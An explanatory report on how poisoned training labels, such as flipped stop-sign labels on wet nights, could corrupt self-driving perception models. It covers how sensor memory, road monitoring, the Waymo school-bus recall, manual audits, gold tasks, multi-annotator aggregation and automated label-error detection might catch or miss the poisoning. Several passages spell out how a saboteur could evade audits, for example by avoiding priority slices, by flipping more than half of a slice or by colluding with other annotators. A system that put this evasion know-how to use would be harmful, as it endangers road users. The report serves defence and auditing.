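Lidar and radar can detect people and vehicles as solid obstacles without identifying them. Whether this protects against corrupted labels depends on the software. A single 3D box often labels both camera and lidar data, so deleting a pedestrian's box would train a combined detector to ignore the pedestrian in both. The deletion would not affect a separate rule that brakes for any solid object in the car's path. Agreement between sensors does not prove safety either. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an attack that deceives systems combining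 cameras and lidar by keeping the false evidence consistent across both.

Surrounding traffic can help by chance. If the car ahead halts at a stop sign, the car behind it has to stop too, although it might then follow the first car straight through the junction. This protection is absent on an empty road. Remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere responds to a car's requests for help, works only when the car registers some uncertainty. If the model classifies the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with high confidence, nothing triggers a request.

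In a car with driver assistance, the driver may see the sign and brake. That protects people on the road, but the driver may conclude that the system is unreliable in the rain and never report the failure.

### Signs that cars remember

Evidence about repeated views comes from a different kind of attack, one that doesn't tamper with training data. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stickers on real signs could hide the signs from cars on sale to the public. The team, mostly at the University of California, Irvine, presented the work at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The study is useful here because it distinguishes a detector's output in a single frame from the behaviour of the whole car.

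The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from popular brands, all 2023 or 2024 models. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both. The researchers recreated three published methods for designing stickers and used each with two public detectors. They tested each of the resulting 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker design three times on the roof of a car park, in sunshine and at 5 miles per hour.

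Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign on all three runs, and the rest never did. Both involved stop signs and the car that recognised both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, while the papers that introduced the stickers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against detectors the stickers were not designed for.

To find out why, the team showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and kept it there until they passed its position. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds. A sticker therefore has to work almost all the time, because one short lapse lets the car store the sign.

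Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas. They divide the approach to a sign into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise what it detects. If fⱼ is the chance that the attack works in stretch j, the chance of hiding a real sign from the whole system, H, and the chance of making a false one appear, A, are

H = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

A = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

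With five stretches and a 50 per cent chance of success in each, an attacker would hide a real sign only 3 per cent of the time but make a false one appear 97 per cent of the time. In UC Irvine's (2025) account of the study, Wang said this memory made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

The same formulas give a rough estimate of how much memory could help a model trained on corrupted labels. If the model misses wet-night stop signs 60 per cent of the time, and each stretch is independent of the others, the car would miss the sign in all five stretches only 8 per cent of the time. If the model misses them 90 per cent of the time, that figure rises to 59 per cent. But the stretches are unlikely to be independent, because the rain, the darkness and the sign are the same throughout the approach. A model that misses the sign at 40 metres for those reasons may well miss it at 20.

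Memory would make false boxes more dangerous. If the model had a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a reflection for a stop sign in each of five independent stretches, the car would store a false sign 41 per cent of the time. The saboteur who relabels stop signs as speed-limit signs could benefit in the same way, because the car might remember a speed limit that does not exist.

The study's own results for stop signs do not show that memory protected the cars. Only two of the four cars recognised stop signs. The stickers fooled the one that kept a detected sign in memory for at least a minute, but none of them fooled the one that lost it within 20 seconds. Two cars are too few to settle whether memory helps, but something else must explain why the second car resisted every sticker.

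The formulas also count an attack as a failure if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it, even though a car that has to brake by itself may then be too close to stop. One sticker design hid the sign from a detector in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The calculated chance of hiding the sign from the whole system was 6.6 per cent. Yet a car braking hard from 25 miles per hour needs about 10 metres to stop on a dry road, and more on a wet one.

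Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands. The tested cars were consumer models that mainly display signs to a driver, and robotaxis may use their memory differently.

### How many failures before someone notices

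If the fault gets past all of this, the next chance to find it is on the road. Each time a car drives through a stop sign, there is some chance p that a passenger, a witness or the developer's own monitoring will notice and report it. The chance that n failures all go unreported is (1 − p)ⁿ. Reaching a 95 per cent chance of at least one report takes 299 failures if p is 1 per cent and 29 if p is 10 per cent. A single report may not be enough, because engineers might treat it as an isolated mistake.

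How long it takes for someone to report the fault depends on the other safeguards. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and meets a stop sign every two miles. If 1 per cent of those encounters happen on wet nights, that makes 10,000 a week. Without a map, the cars would drive through thousands of stop signs on the first rainy night, and somebody would soon notice. If the map prevented all but one in a thousand of these failures, about ten a week would remain, and it would take some 30 weeks to reach the same 95 per cent chance of a report. The map would prevent thousands of failures but also delay the discovery of the fault.

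The developer can avoid that delay by recording every time the cameras fail to confirm a sign on the map. If cameras normally miss 2 per cent of signs, wet nights should produce about 200 such records a week, whereas the corrupted model would produce 10,000. This method works only for objects that appear on a map, and only if someone sorts the records by weather.

### Waymo and the school buses

Incidents involving Waymo's cars show how a real fault confined to one situation was discovered. In many parts of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side. From autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed buses displaying these signals. The defect behind Waymo's recall was a software fault that the company itself had introduced, not sabotage.

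Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After that change, when a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove it on to clear the road. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

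The fault therefore arose after perception, in predicting what other road users would do and deciding how to drive based on that prediction. It resembles targeted mislabelling only in that the cars drove normally in most situations and broke the law in one. A map could not have helped, because a stop arm moves with its bus.

The recalled behaviour caused no collisions. Waymo said in the filing that the systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions were fully working as the cars passed the buses. A car can break a traffic rule without hitting anyone, and a saboteur who corrupted only stop-sign labels would leave the detection of pedestrians and cross traffic largely intact.

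Waymo's monitoring detected the fault. The first known event was on 22 September, about a week after the company deployed the release widely. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause, and on 30 October a safety committee approved an urgent fix. The company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet was then driving about 2 million miles a week. At that rate, it would have covered about 18 million miles between the wide release and the end of the repair.

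Outsiders discovered the problem partly by luck. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report about one incident in Atlanta. It judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far the fleet had driven. The Atlanta case also prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own recordings. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district found violations going back to the first week of classes in August. The district's bus drivers had not reported any of them.

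School Transportation News reports that the recordings existed because the district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers. Education Week (2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district, in another city where Waymo operates, had no documented violations. The cars may have driven better there, or there may have been fewer cameras to record them. Stop signs rarely have cameras, and there are fewer witnesses on a wet night than outside a school in the morning, so a similar fault with stop signs could last longer.

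Waymo's response to the district also shows how an overall figure can hide a narrow fault. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* recounts that the district asked the company to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo declined. The company told a television station that its cars had twelve times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. That figure can be true and still be almost no evidence of how the cars behave around school buses, since encounters with a stopped bus are a tiny part of their driving. Waymo also met the district and discussed collecting data together on the buses' light patterns, which addressed the problem more directly.

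### After the fix

The violations continued after the repair. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put Austin's total at 24 by mid-January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, examined a 12 January incident that took place in daylight, in clear weather and on a dry road.

According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Following the other traffic would not have helped either, since six vehicles passed the bus in all, four of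 them before the assistant replied.

From the outside, the violation on 12 January looked like the earlier ones, but a person's wrong answer had led to it. Engineers who fix one cause may therefore wrongly conclude that they have solved the whole problem, or that the fix has failed.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not found that the fix failed, but will examine whether it was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Both statements can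 be true if most of the later incidents happened over the winter. However, the months since March include the summer holidays, and violations can occur without being cited.

Waymo's trouble became widespread soon after a particular release, so its engineers could look for the original cause in what had changed. A developer with corrupted labels might not have that advantage. If a supplier had been mislabelling stop signs in wet-night images for years, there might be no obvious starting date.

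A developer can still limit the danger before it understands the cause. When Waymo found in 2026 that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. A developer whose cars were missing stop signs on wet nights could suspend service in heavy rain after dark, or make the cars obey every stop sign on the map, whether or not the cameras detect it. But the corrupted labels would still be in the archive, and the next model trained on them could learn the same fault.

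## Checking samples, annotators and suppliers by hand

A developer that doubts its labels can pay people to recheck them against the images. This audit finds both honest and planted mistakes, and the planted ones are harder to notice when honest ones are common.

### How many labels are wrong without sabotage

Roboflow (2020), a computer-vision software company, hand-checked the 15,000 images in a driving dataset from the online school Udacity and found problems in 4,986 of them, or 33 per cent. Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no box. Some boxes were far too large, some were duplicates and some contained nothing. Roboflow also found 217 images that showed cars, people or lights but had no labels at all. According to VentureBeat, an outside firm called Autti had labelled the dataset using machine learning and human workers. VentureBeat also reported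 that the footage came from daytime drives in and around Mountain View, California, which rules out darkness as an explanation for the missing labels.

News coverage treated the errors as a possible danger to the public. Udacity disputed this in a reply that Sophos added to *Self-driving car dataset missing labels for pedestrians, cyclists* on 20 February 2020. Udacity said it had created the dataset years earlier, purely for teaching, and had not presented it as complete. It also said the project had been inactive for three years and its car had driven only on a closed test track. Roboflow's founder told Sophos that the dataset was of particularly poor quality compared with datasets from other fields. The case shows how bad an outside firm's labels can be, but it is not evidence about the error rate in production vehicles.

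Errors in a third of the images could come from a much smaller share of the labels. The corrected version, Roboflow's *Udacity Self Driving Car Dataset* (2020), has 97,942 labels, or about 6.5 per image. If errors were spread evenly across the images, an error rate of 6 per cent per label would be enough to affect a third of them. Errors probably cluster in crowded scenes, in which case the true rate was higher.

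Better-known research datasets contain errors too. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) had experts search the Cityscapes validation images for every visible object and found that the original annotators had missed 11.1 per cent of them. Experts also checked samples of the original labels and found the wrong class on 2.4 per cent in Cityscapes and 3.4 per cent in KITTI, with a margin of about 2 percentage points either way. When the researchers compared the original Cityscapes labels with their crowd's answers instead, they got only 0.1 per cent, so a measured error rate depends heavily on who judges the labels and how. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 18 per cent of pedestrian labels in KITTI were missing or badly placed.

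*Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (Mishra and Lone, 2025) gives the closest published error rates for labelling stop signs on wet nights. Its dataset contains Indian road signs at night, some of them in rain. The researchers' checks found that annotators had missed 3.12 per cent of the signs. A second check of the classes found 0.47 per cent wrong, and a third found no errors. These rates are low partly because the researchers discarded frames in which glare or blur hid every sign, and put signs that annotators could not identify in an "unknown" class. A commercial supplier working quickly, without such a class, would probably make more errors.

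### What a random sample misses

In the stop-sign training set, a saboteur has changed 600 of 1,000,000 labels, all of them on the 1,000 stop signs filmed on wet nights. Suppose 2 per cent of the other labels are wrong by accident. An auditor who draws 10,000 labels at random will find about 6 planted errors and about 200 accidental ones. The measured error rate will be about 2.06 per cent instead of 2.00. Chance alone typically shifts the result of a sample this size by 0.14 percentage points, so the auditor would not notice the difference.

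The same sample could expose the attack if somebody sorted it by class and condition. About 10 of the 10,000 labels would come from the slice, and about 6 of those would be wrong. Even if honest annotators mislabelled 8 per cent of wet-night signs, six or more errors in ten labels would occur by chance in only about one such set in 24,000. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, however, the sample would contain only about one planted error from the slice, which could not be distinguished from an honest mistake.

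Drawing labels from the slice itself is much more efficient. Thirty of them would contain about 18 planted errors. As with reports of failures on the road, the chance of at least one hit rises with the number of tries. For n labels drawn at random from a slice with flip rate r, it is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Flip rate in the group sampled | Labels needed for a 95% chance of one planted error |
|---|---|
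| 60% | 4 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.06% (the whole dataset) | 4,992 |

One wrong label is only a reason to look further, because honest annotators make mistakes too. Suppose they get 8 per cent of the slice wrong and a saboteur raises the error rate to 18 per cent. An auditor needs to check about 120 labels to distinguish the two rates, and could raise an alarm at 15 or more errors. That rule would give a false alarm about one time in twenty, and miss the sabotage about as often.

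The formula also assumes that draws are independent, but repeated frames of the same sign are not. An auditor would learn little from 30 frames of two signs, so the audit should take one frame from each of 30 different signs.

To find deleted boxes, the auditor has to sample the footage and look for signs without labels, because a deleted box leaves no label to sample. If one wet-night frame in 50 shows a stop sign, the auditor would have to search about 1,500 frames to find 30 signs. Choosing frames near stop signs on a map would reduce the work. In the 2026 study by Penquitt and colleagues, one person needed about 3 seconds to search a street image for one class of object. At that speed, three people could each search all 1,500 frames in under four hours of combined work.

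Safety standards leave these choices to the developer. Chachuła, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022), in *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets*, point out that under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, the rate of mislabelled data should be acceptably low, but that there is no standard procedure for reviewing labels. A developer could report an overall error rate of 2.06 per cent without checking the labels for stop signs on wet nights.

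### Choosing which slices to check

The work grows quickly if every slice is checked. With 20 classes and 12 conditions there are 240 slices, and checking 30 labels from each means 7,200 checks. If the developer also examines pairs of conditions, the 12 conditions form 66 pairs, which gives 1,320 slices and 39,600 checks. Some conditions, such as day and night, cannot occur together, so the real number would be somewhat lower.

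If the developer records rain and darkness separately, auditors need to sample pairs of conditions to isolate wet nights. Suppose the training set has 5,000 stop signs filmed at night, including the 1,000 in rain. The 600 planted errors are then 12 per cent of the night-time stop signs, and a sample of 30 would contain only three or four. An auditor who checked only single conditions could easily mistake them for honest errors.

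Published timings suggest that checking samples by hand is feasible. Penquitt and colleagues collected 11 judgements per object, which together took about 18 seconds in the street datasets. At that pace, 7,200 checks would take 36 hours and 39,600 would take 198. The most careful pedestrian check in the 2025 study by Penquitt and colleagues took 125 seconds per box, which would raise the totals to about 250 and 1,370 hours. By comparison, drawing one box in that study took 44 seconds on average, so labelling a million objects would take some 12,000 hours. These timings leave out finding suitable footage and settling disputes. A researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that manual review was not economically viable given the amount of data, which is a strong objection to reviewing every label but a weaker one to reviewing 30 per slice.

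As in testing, some slices will look bad by chance. With an honest mistake rate of 8 per cent, about 2 of 240 slices, or 11 of 1,320, will show seven or more errors in a sample of 30. The auditors can draw a larger sample from each slice with that many errors before accusing anybody.

A developer that cannot check every slice of its data should start with those where an undetected fault could hurt someone. It should check pedestrians at night, cyclists at dusk and stop signs held by crossing guards before permanent stop signs, whose locations a map can also supply. It should also pay attention to slices labelled mostly by a few people, because corrupting them would take fewer accomplices.

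A saboteur who learned the priority list could target slices that are not on it, so part of the budget should go to slices chosen at random. These random checks give each unlisted slice only a little protection. If the developer always checks 60 priority slices and adds 60 random ones from the other 1,260, each unlisted slice has a 4.8 per cent chance of being checked per round. It would take about 14 rounds to reach an even chance of checking a particular one at least once.

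Slice audits are weakest for conditions that nobody recorded, such as a sign beside a parked van or behind a wet patch on the lens. An engineer at a carmaker told Saeeda and colleagues that teams cannot write explicit guidelines for unknown scenarios, and sampling plans have the same problem. It helps to record more conditions, as Mishra and Lone did when they noted rain, glare, blur and low light for their images. Auditors can also note what the images with wrong labels have in common, and software can group images by appearance without any recorded conditions.

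### Gold tasks

A developer or supplier can test annotators as they work by mixing in gold tasks, which are items with a known correct answer. Gold tasks are good at exposing people who answer carelessly or at random. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, a 2021 paper on online labelling work, cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold tasks should be the square root of the number of labels a person provides.

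Under that rule, someone who labels 10,000 objects gets 100 gold tasks. If these mirror the training set, where stop signs on wet nights make up one label in a thousand, about nine annotators in ten will never get a gold task showing one. A saboteur who mislabels only those signs could still label every other gold task correctly.

The developer can add gold tasks from dangerous slices. With five wet-night stop signs as gold tasks, an annotator who mislabels 60 per cent of such signs has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong, but an annotator who mislabels 10 per cent has a 59 per cent chance of getting all five right. Testing 200 annotators this way without reusing signs would take 1,000 verified signs, as many as the slice contains.

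Reusing a few gold tasks for every annotator is cheaper but risky. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that workers can collectively identify gold tasks when a large batch contains only a few, which makes the check ineffective. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also notes that gold tasks are vulnerable to collusion. Software can partly remedy this by generating gold tasks from data with known answers, which *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes as a way to use more of them without raising costs.

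Gold tasks can also help expose a reviewer who is part of the plot. The developer adds some deliberately wrong labels to the batch under review. If an honest reviewer catches 90 per cent of such errors, one who approves ten out of ten needs investigating. The test is useless if the reviewer knows which labels were planted, and the developer has to remove the planted labels afterwards. Gold tasks also cannot detect changes an administrator makes to the database after annotators and reviewers have finished.

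### Labelling the same data twice

A second supplier can check the entire output of the first, including changes made by an administrator. The developer sends both suppliers the same raw footage and compares their labels. If each supplier mislabels 8 per cent of wet-night stop signs through honest error, independently of the other, they will disagree on about 15 per cent of the signs. If a saboteur at one supplier has flipped the labels on 60 per cent of those signs, the suppliers will disagree on more than 60 per cent.

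The second supplier must not see the existing labels. Penquitt and colleagues compared the answers of people who saw a proposed class with those of people who did not. Seeing the proposal made people more likely to choose that class, by 6.1 percentage points in Cityscapes and 16.8 points for kitchen objects in COCO, but had no such effect in KITTI. The bias may be stronger for rain-blurred signs, because people rely more on a suggestion when they are unsure.

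Both suppliers also need the same evidence. Chachuła and colleagues inspected suspicious labels in Waymo's public dataset and found many boxes around objects that were almost completely hidden. They suggest that the original annotators had seen whole video sequences and lidar scans, while the researchers saw only single frames. An auditor with only one frame might delete a correct box.

When two suppliers disagree on a label, someone else has to decide which is right. Among 1,000 wet-night signs, honest errors alone would produce about 150 disagreements. Always accepting the newer label can make the data worse. Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the second supplier mislabels 3 per cent of objects. Accepting all of the second supplier's labels would correct about 194 errors and introduce about 294. Penquitt and colleagues (2025) likewise found that low-quality relabelling could add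 more errors than it fixed.

Collecting several answers from the start avoids some disputes but costs more. For *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024), professional annotators answered each question about a set of traffic signs five times. Asking all six questions five times about each of the 21,678 objects in the set would take about 650,000 answers. Few developers would do this for a whole archive, but collecting five answers for each of the 1,000 stop signs in the slice would take only 5,000.

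Using two suppliers does not guarantee independent work. Both might hire the same subcontractor, start from the same pre-labelling model or follow the same altered instructions, and their labels would then agree even where they are wrong.

### Error tables for each annotator

Once the developer has trusted answers for a sample, it can count each annotator's mistakes by condition. The invented figures below cover three annotators who each labelled 1,000 stop signs.

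| Annotator | Wrong on dry days (of 700) | Wrong on dry nights (of 150) | Wrong on wet days (of 100) | Wrong on wet nights (of 50) | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 35 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 54 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 3 | 32 | 46 |

Annotator B is mildly careless in all conditions and makes the most errors in total. Annotator C is as accurate as A except on scenes shot on wet nights, where C gets 64 per cent of labels wrong. A supplier that ranks its staff by overall accuracy would retrain B and leave C alone.

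A confusion matrix is a table that records how often an annotator gives each answer for each true class. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate one without knowing the true answers. They were working on patient records, where different observers may record different answers for the same patient. Their method needs several people to label the same items.

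The method alternates between two calculations, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out as formulas. It can start from a simple majority vote. Given the current error tables, it works out how probable each true class k is for a sign:

P(k) ∝ π(k) · θ₁(a₁ | k) · θ₂(a₂ | k) · … · θₘ(aₘ | k)

Here π(k) is how common class k is, aⱼ is annotator j's answer, and θⱼ(aⱼ | k) is the probability that annotator j gives this answer when the true class is k. The symbol ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to one. The method then recalculates every error table, using the scaled results in place of known answers, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

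Suppose annotator D is right 95 per cent of the time and annotators E and F are right 60 per cent of the time. Stop signs and speed-limit signs are equally common. D labels a sign "stop", while E and F label it "speed limit". The two possibilities get these weights:

stop: 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.152

speed limit: 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.018

The probability of "stop" is 0.152/0.170, or 89 per cent, although the majority chose "speed limit". When the method updates the error tables, it counts this sign as 0.89 of a stop sign and 0.11 of a speed-limit sign.

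*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which two of twelve annotators were adversaries. With five answers per item, the Dawid–Skene method recovered 94.4 per cent of the true labels, compared with 87.3 per cent for majority voting. But the simulation did not test a saboteur who mislabels only one slice of the data and labels the rest well.

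### Where the method breaks down

The basic method assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item of a class, so it would merge C's wet-night errors into an overall error rate of 4.6 per cent for stop signs. Using a separate table of error rates for each condition solves this. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes such tables for fairness research, where an annotator may be less accurate about one group of people than another. The same calculation works with wet nights in place of a group.

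Keeping separate tables for each condition takes a lot of data. For 200 annotators and 20 classes, the ordinary tables hold 80,000 numbers, and splitting them by 12 conditions raises that to 960,000, almost as many as there are labels in the training set. The developer can shrink the task by recording only a few dangerous mistakes, such as labelling a stop sign as a speed limit sign or a pedestrian as background.

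Another extension, GLAD, estimates each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability. This protects honest annotators who happen to receive many blurred signs. It could also help colluding saboteurs, since their disagreement with honest annotators might lead the software to rate the images as difficult.

Collusion is a more basic problem, because the Dawid–Skene method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose annotator G is right 90 per cent of the time, and H and J are each right 80 per cent of the time. G answers "stop", and the other two answer "speed limit". The method gives "speed limit" a probability of 64 per cent. But if J copied H, their two answers are one piece of evidence, and the correct calculation gives "stop" a probability of 69 per cent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar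 case with three language models, two of which share mistakes, and the method again picks the wrong answer.

Shared errors also make the method overestimate its own accuracy. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used it to estimate an upper limit on how often two language models would agree on a false claim. For some pairs, the measured rate was above that limit, because the method had counted agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim was true.

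Some methods look for colluding annotators directly. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) tries to identify them from their answers alone, but assumes that honest annotators work independently and do better than guessing, and it can tolerate only a limited number of adversaries. If everyone who labelled a slice is colluding, comparing their answers cannot expose them, and the developer needs trusted answers from elsewhere.

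### Telling sabotage from mistakes

If an audit finds that 18 of 30 stop signs on wet nights have the wrong label, three comparisons help narrow down the cause.

One clue is the direction of the errors. Honest annotators who struggle with a blurred sign will miss it, mark it as unknown or choose among several similar signs. If all 18 wrong labels are "speed limit", that points to a common cause. The auditors should also look for speed-limit signs labelled "stop", since some should appear if people simply confuse the two signs.

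The distribution of errors across conditions can also help distinguish sabotage from honest mistakes. Rain and darkness make every sign harder to read, so annotators should mislabel more give-way and no-entry signs too. If they get 60 per cent of stop signs wrong on wet nights but only 8 per cent of other signs, poor visibility is an unlikely explanation. It is even less likely if clear pictures of stop signs are mislabelled as often as blurred ones. A careful saboteur could mislabel only blurred stop signs, but would then have fewer labels to corrupt.

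The auditors should also compare annotators who worked on similar pictures, because raw totals alone would be unfair to someone who received most of the night footage.

| Likely cause | Wrong answers | Conditions affected | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures that are hard to read | Varied, with many missed signs | All signs in poor visibility | Nearly everyone |
| Carelessness | Varied | Most conditions | One annotator |
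| Misunderstood instruction | Mostly the same | Wherever the instruction applies | One team, or everyone who read it |
| Dishonest annotators | Mostly the same | One slice | One person or a small group |
| Changes by an administrator | Mostly the same | One slice | Spread across many accounts |

Misunderstood or unclear instructions can look exactly like sabotage, because they can lead one team to make identical errors in one condition. An annotation specialist told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators had systematically mislabelled some subsets, giving red cars as an example, and suggested that supervisors might have interpreted the task differently. Another interviewee recalled that it was initially unclear how to label objects in poor visibility.

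The three comparisons can therefore rule out some innocent explanations, but they cannot establish intent. The auditors still have to read the instructions the team received and ask the annotators to explain their labels. An honest annotator who misread a rule can usually point to it, and will probably repeat the mistake on new pictures until someone corrects it.

Reviewers can correct the labels in the slice before they know why they are wrong. At 18 seconds per sign, checking the class on all 1,000 wet-night stop signs would take about five hours. The cause matters more for deciding what to examine next. A misread instruction casts doubt on other labels made under the same rule, a dishonest annotator casts doubt on everything from that account, and a dishonest administrator casts doubt on every batch they could edit.

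## Searching the whole dataset for wrong labels by computer

A computer can score every label in a dataset by comparing it with other evidence about the object, such as a model's prediction, the labels on similar images, data from another sensor or a map. People can then review the most suspicious labels first. This method works well for scattered mistakes, but poorly for planted ones if the attacker's labels have also influenced the other evidence.

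### Comparing labels with a model's predictions

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, look for labels that a model confidently contradicts. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them and uses it to predict the classes in the fifth. After five rounds, every object has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. For each class j, software then calculates a threshold, which is the average probability of j among the nⱼ objects labelled j:

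tⱼ = (1/nⱼ) · Σ p(j)

An object not labelled j is suspected of being a j if its p(j) is at least tⱼ. If several classes meet their thresholds, the method chooses the most probable one. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile", a broader class.

Suppose the threshold for "stop" is 0.97. A daytime stop sign accidentally labelled "speed limit" might get a probability of 0.99 for "stop", so the software would flag it. But an ideal model that has learned from the corrupted wet-night labels gives every stop sign in that slice a probability of only 0.4 for "stop", so the software would flag none of the 600 planted errors.

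Holding out a fifth of the data doesn't solve this, because each fifth contains about 120 of the planted labels and the model learns the same false rule from the other 480. Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on an object's true class, but here it also depends on the weather.

Loss inspection ranks labels by the penalty they give the model, −log p(y). For an ideal model that has learned the slice, the penalties depend on the flip rate:

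| Flip rate in the slice | Loss on a wrong label | Loss on a correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |

When more than half the labels in the slice are wrong, the order reverses, so at 60 per cent the 400 correct labels look more suspicious than the 600 wrong ones. A reviewer who started with the highest losses would find correct labels on signs that are hard to read, and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

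Even if fewer than half of the targeted objects are mislabelled, ranking labels by loss would put accidental errors elsewhere in the dataset first. If 2 per cent of ordinary labels are wrong, the model gives a wrong label a probability of about 0.02 or less, for a loss of at least 3.9. In a dataset with 20,000 accidental errors, reviewers would have to check most of them before reaching planted labels with a loss of 1.2.

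Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, prove that if random errors occur at the same rate throughout the data and are spread evenly over all the wrong classes, the losses separate right from wrong labels up to an error rate of nearly (C − 1)/C, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, this limit is 90 per cent. If all the wrong labels name the same class, the limit is again 50 per cent.

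These methods rely on networks learning consistent patterns before they memorise random errors, so a scattered wrong label stands out. Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVDC*, a study from Mercedes-Benz's North American research arm, warn that this fails when the errors are consistent. The model may then learn the errors as features of the objects and predict the same wrong labels.

### Comparing images with one another

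Another approach is to check whether an image's label fits the labels on similar images. A neural network turns each image into a feature vector, a list of numbers, and similar images get similar vectors. Neighbour disagreement is the share of the k most similar images that carry a different label:

d(i) = (1/k) · Σ [yⱼ ≠ yᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 if image j has a different label from image i, and 0 if the labels match. With k = 20 and 16 neighbours labelled differently, the score is 0.8.

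A prototype audit instead compares each image with the average of every class. If fᵢ is the image's feature vector and μ_c is the average vector of all images labelled c, the score is

s(i) = max over c of (fᵢ · μ_c) − fᵢ · μ_yᵢ

The dot products measure similarity, so the score is how much better the image fits some other class than its assigned one, or zero if the assigned class fits best. Wrong labels distort the averages, so a trimmed version recalculates each average after dropping the 20% of images in the class that are furthest from it.

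Spectral methods, which go back to *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), look for a hidden group inside each class. They subtract the class average from every vector, find the direction v in which the vectors vary most, and score each image by how far it lies along that direction:

s(i) = (v · (fᵢ − μ))²

The idea is that poisoned images differ from the rest of their class in a common way and so increase the class's spread in one direction. SPECTRE, a later method, first estimates the class's normal spread while limiting the influence of outliers, which makes a small poisoned group stand out more. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against a backdoor that alters images. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean images on a dataset of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50 per cent on another dataset, STL10.

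### Features that the attacker cannot influence

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, published in October 2026, Arnab Dey and Mohammad Mahfuzul Islam tested whether the formula or the source of the feature vectors matters more. They used FLIP, the label-only attack by Jha and colleagues, to change 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10. Then they ran the same audits on feature vectors from different networks.

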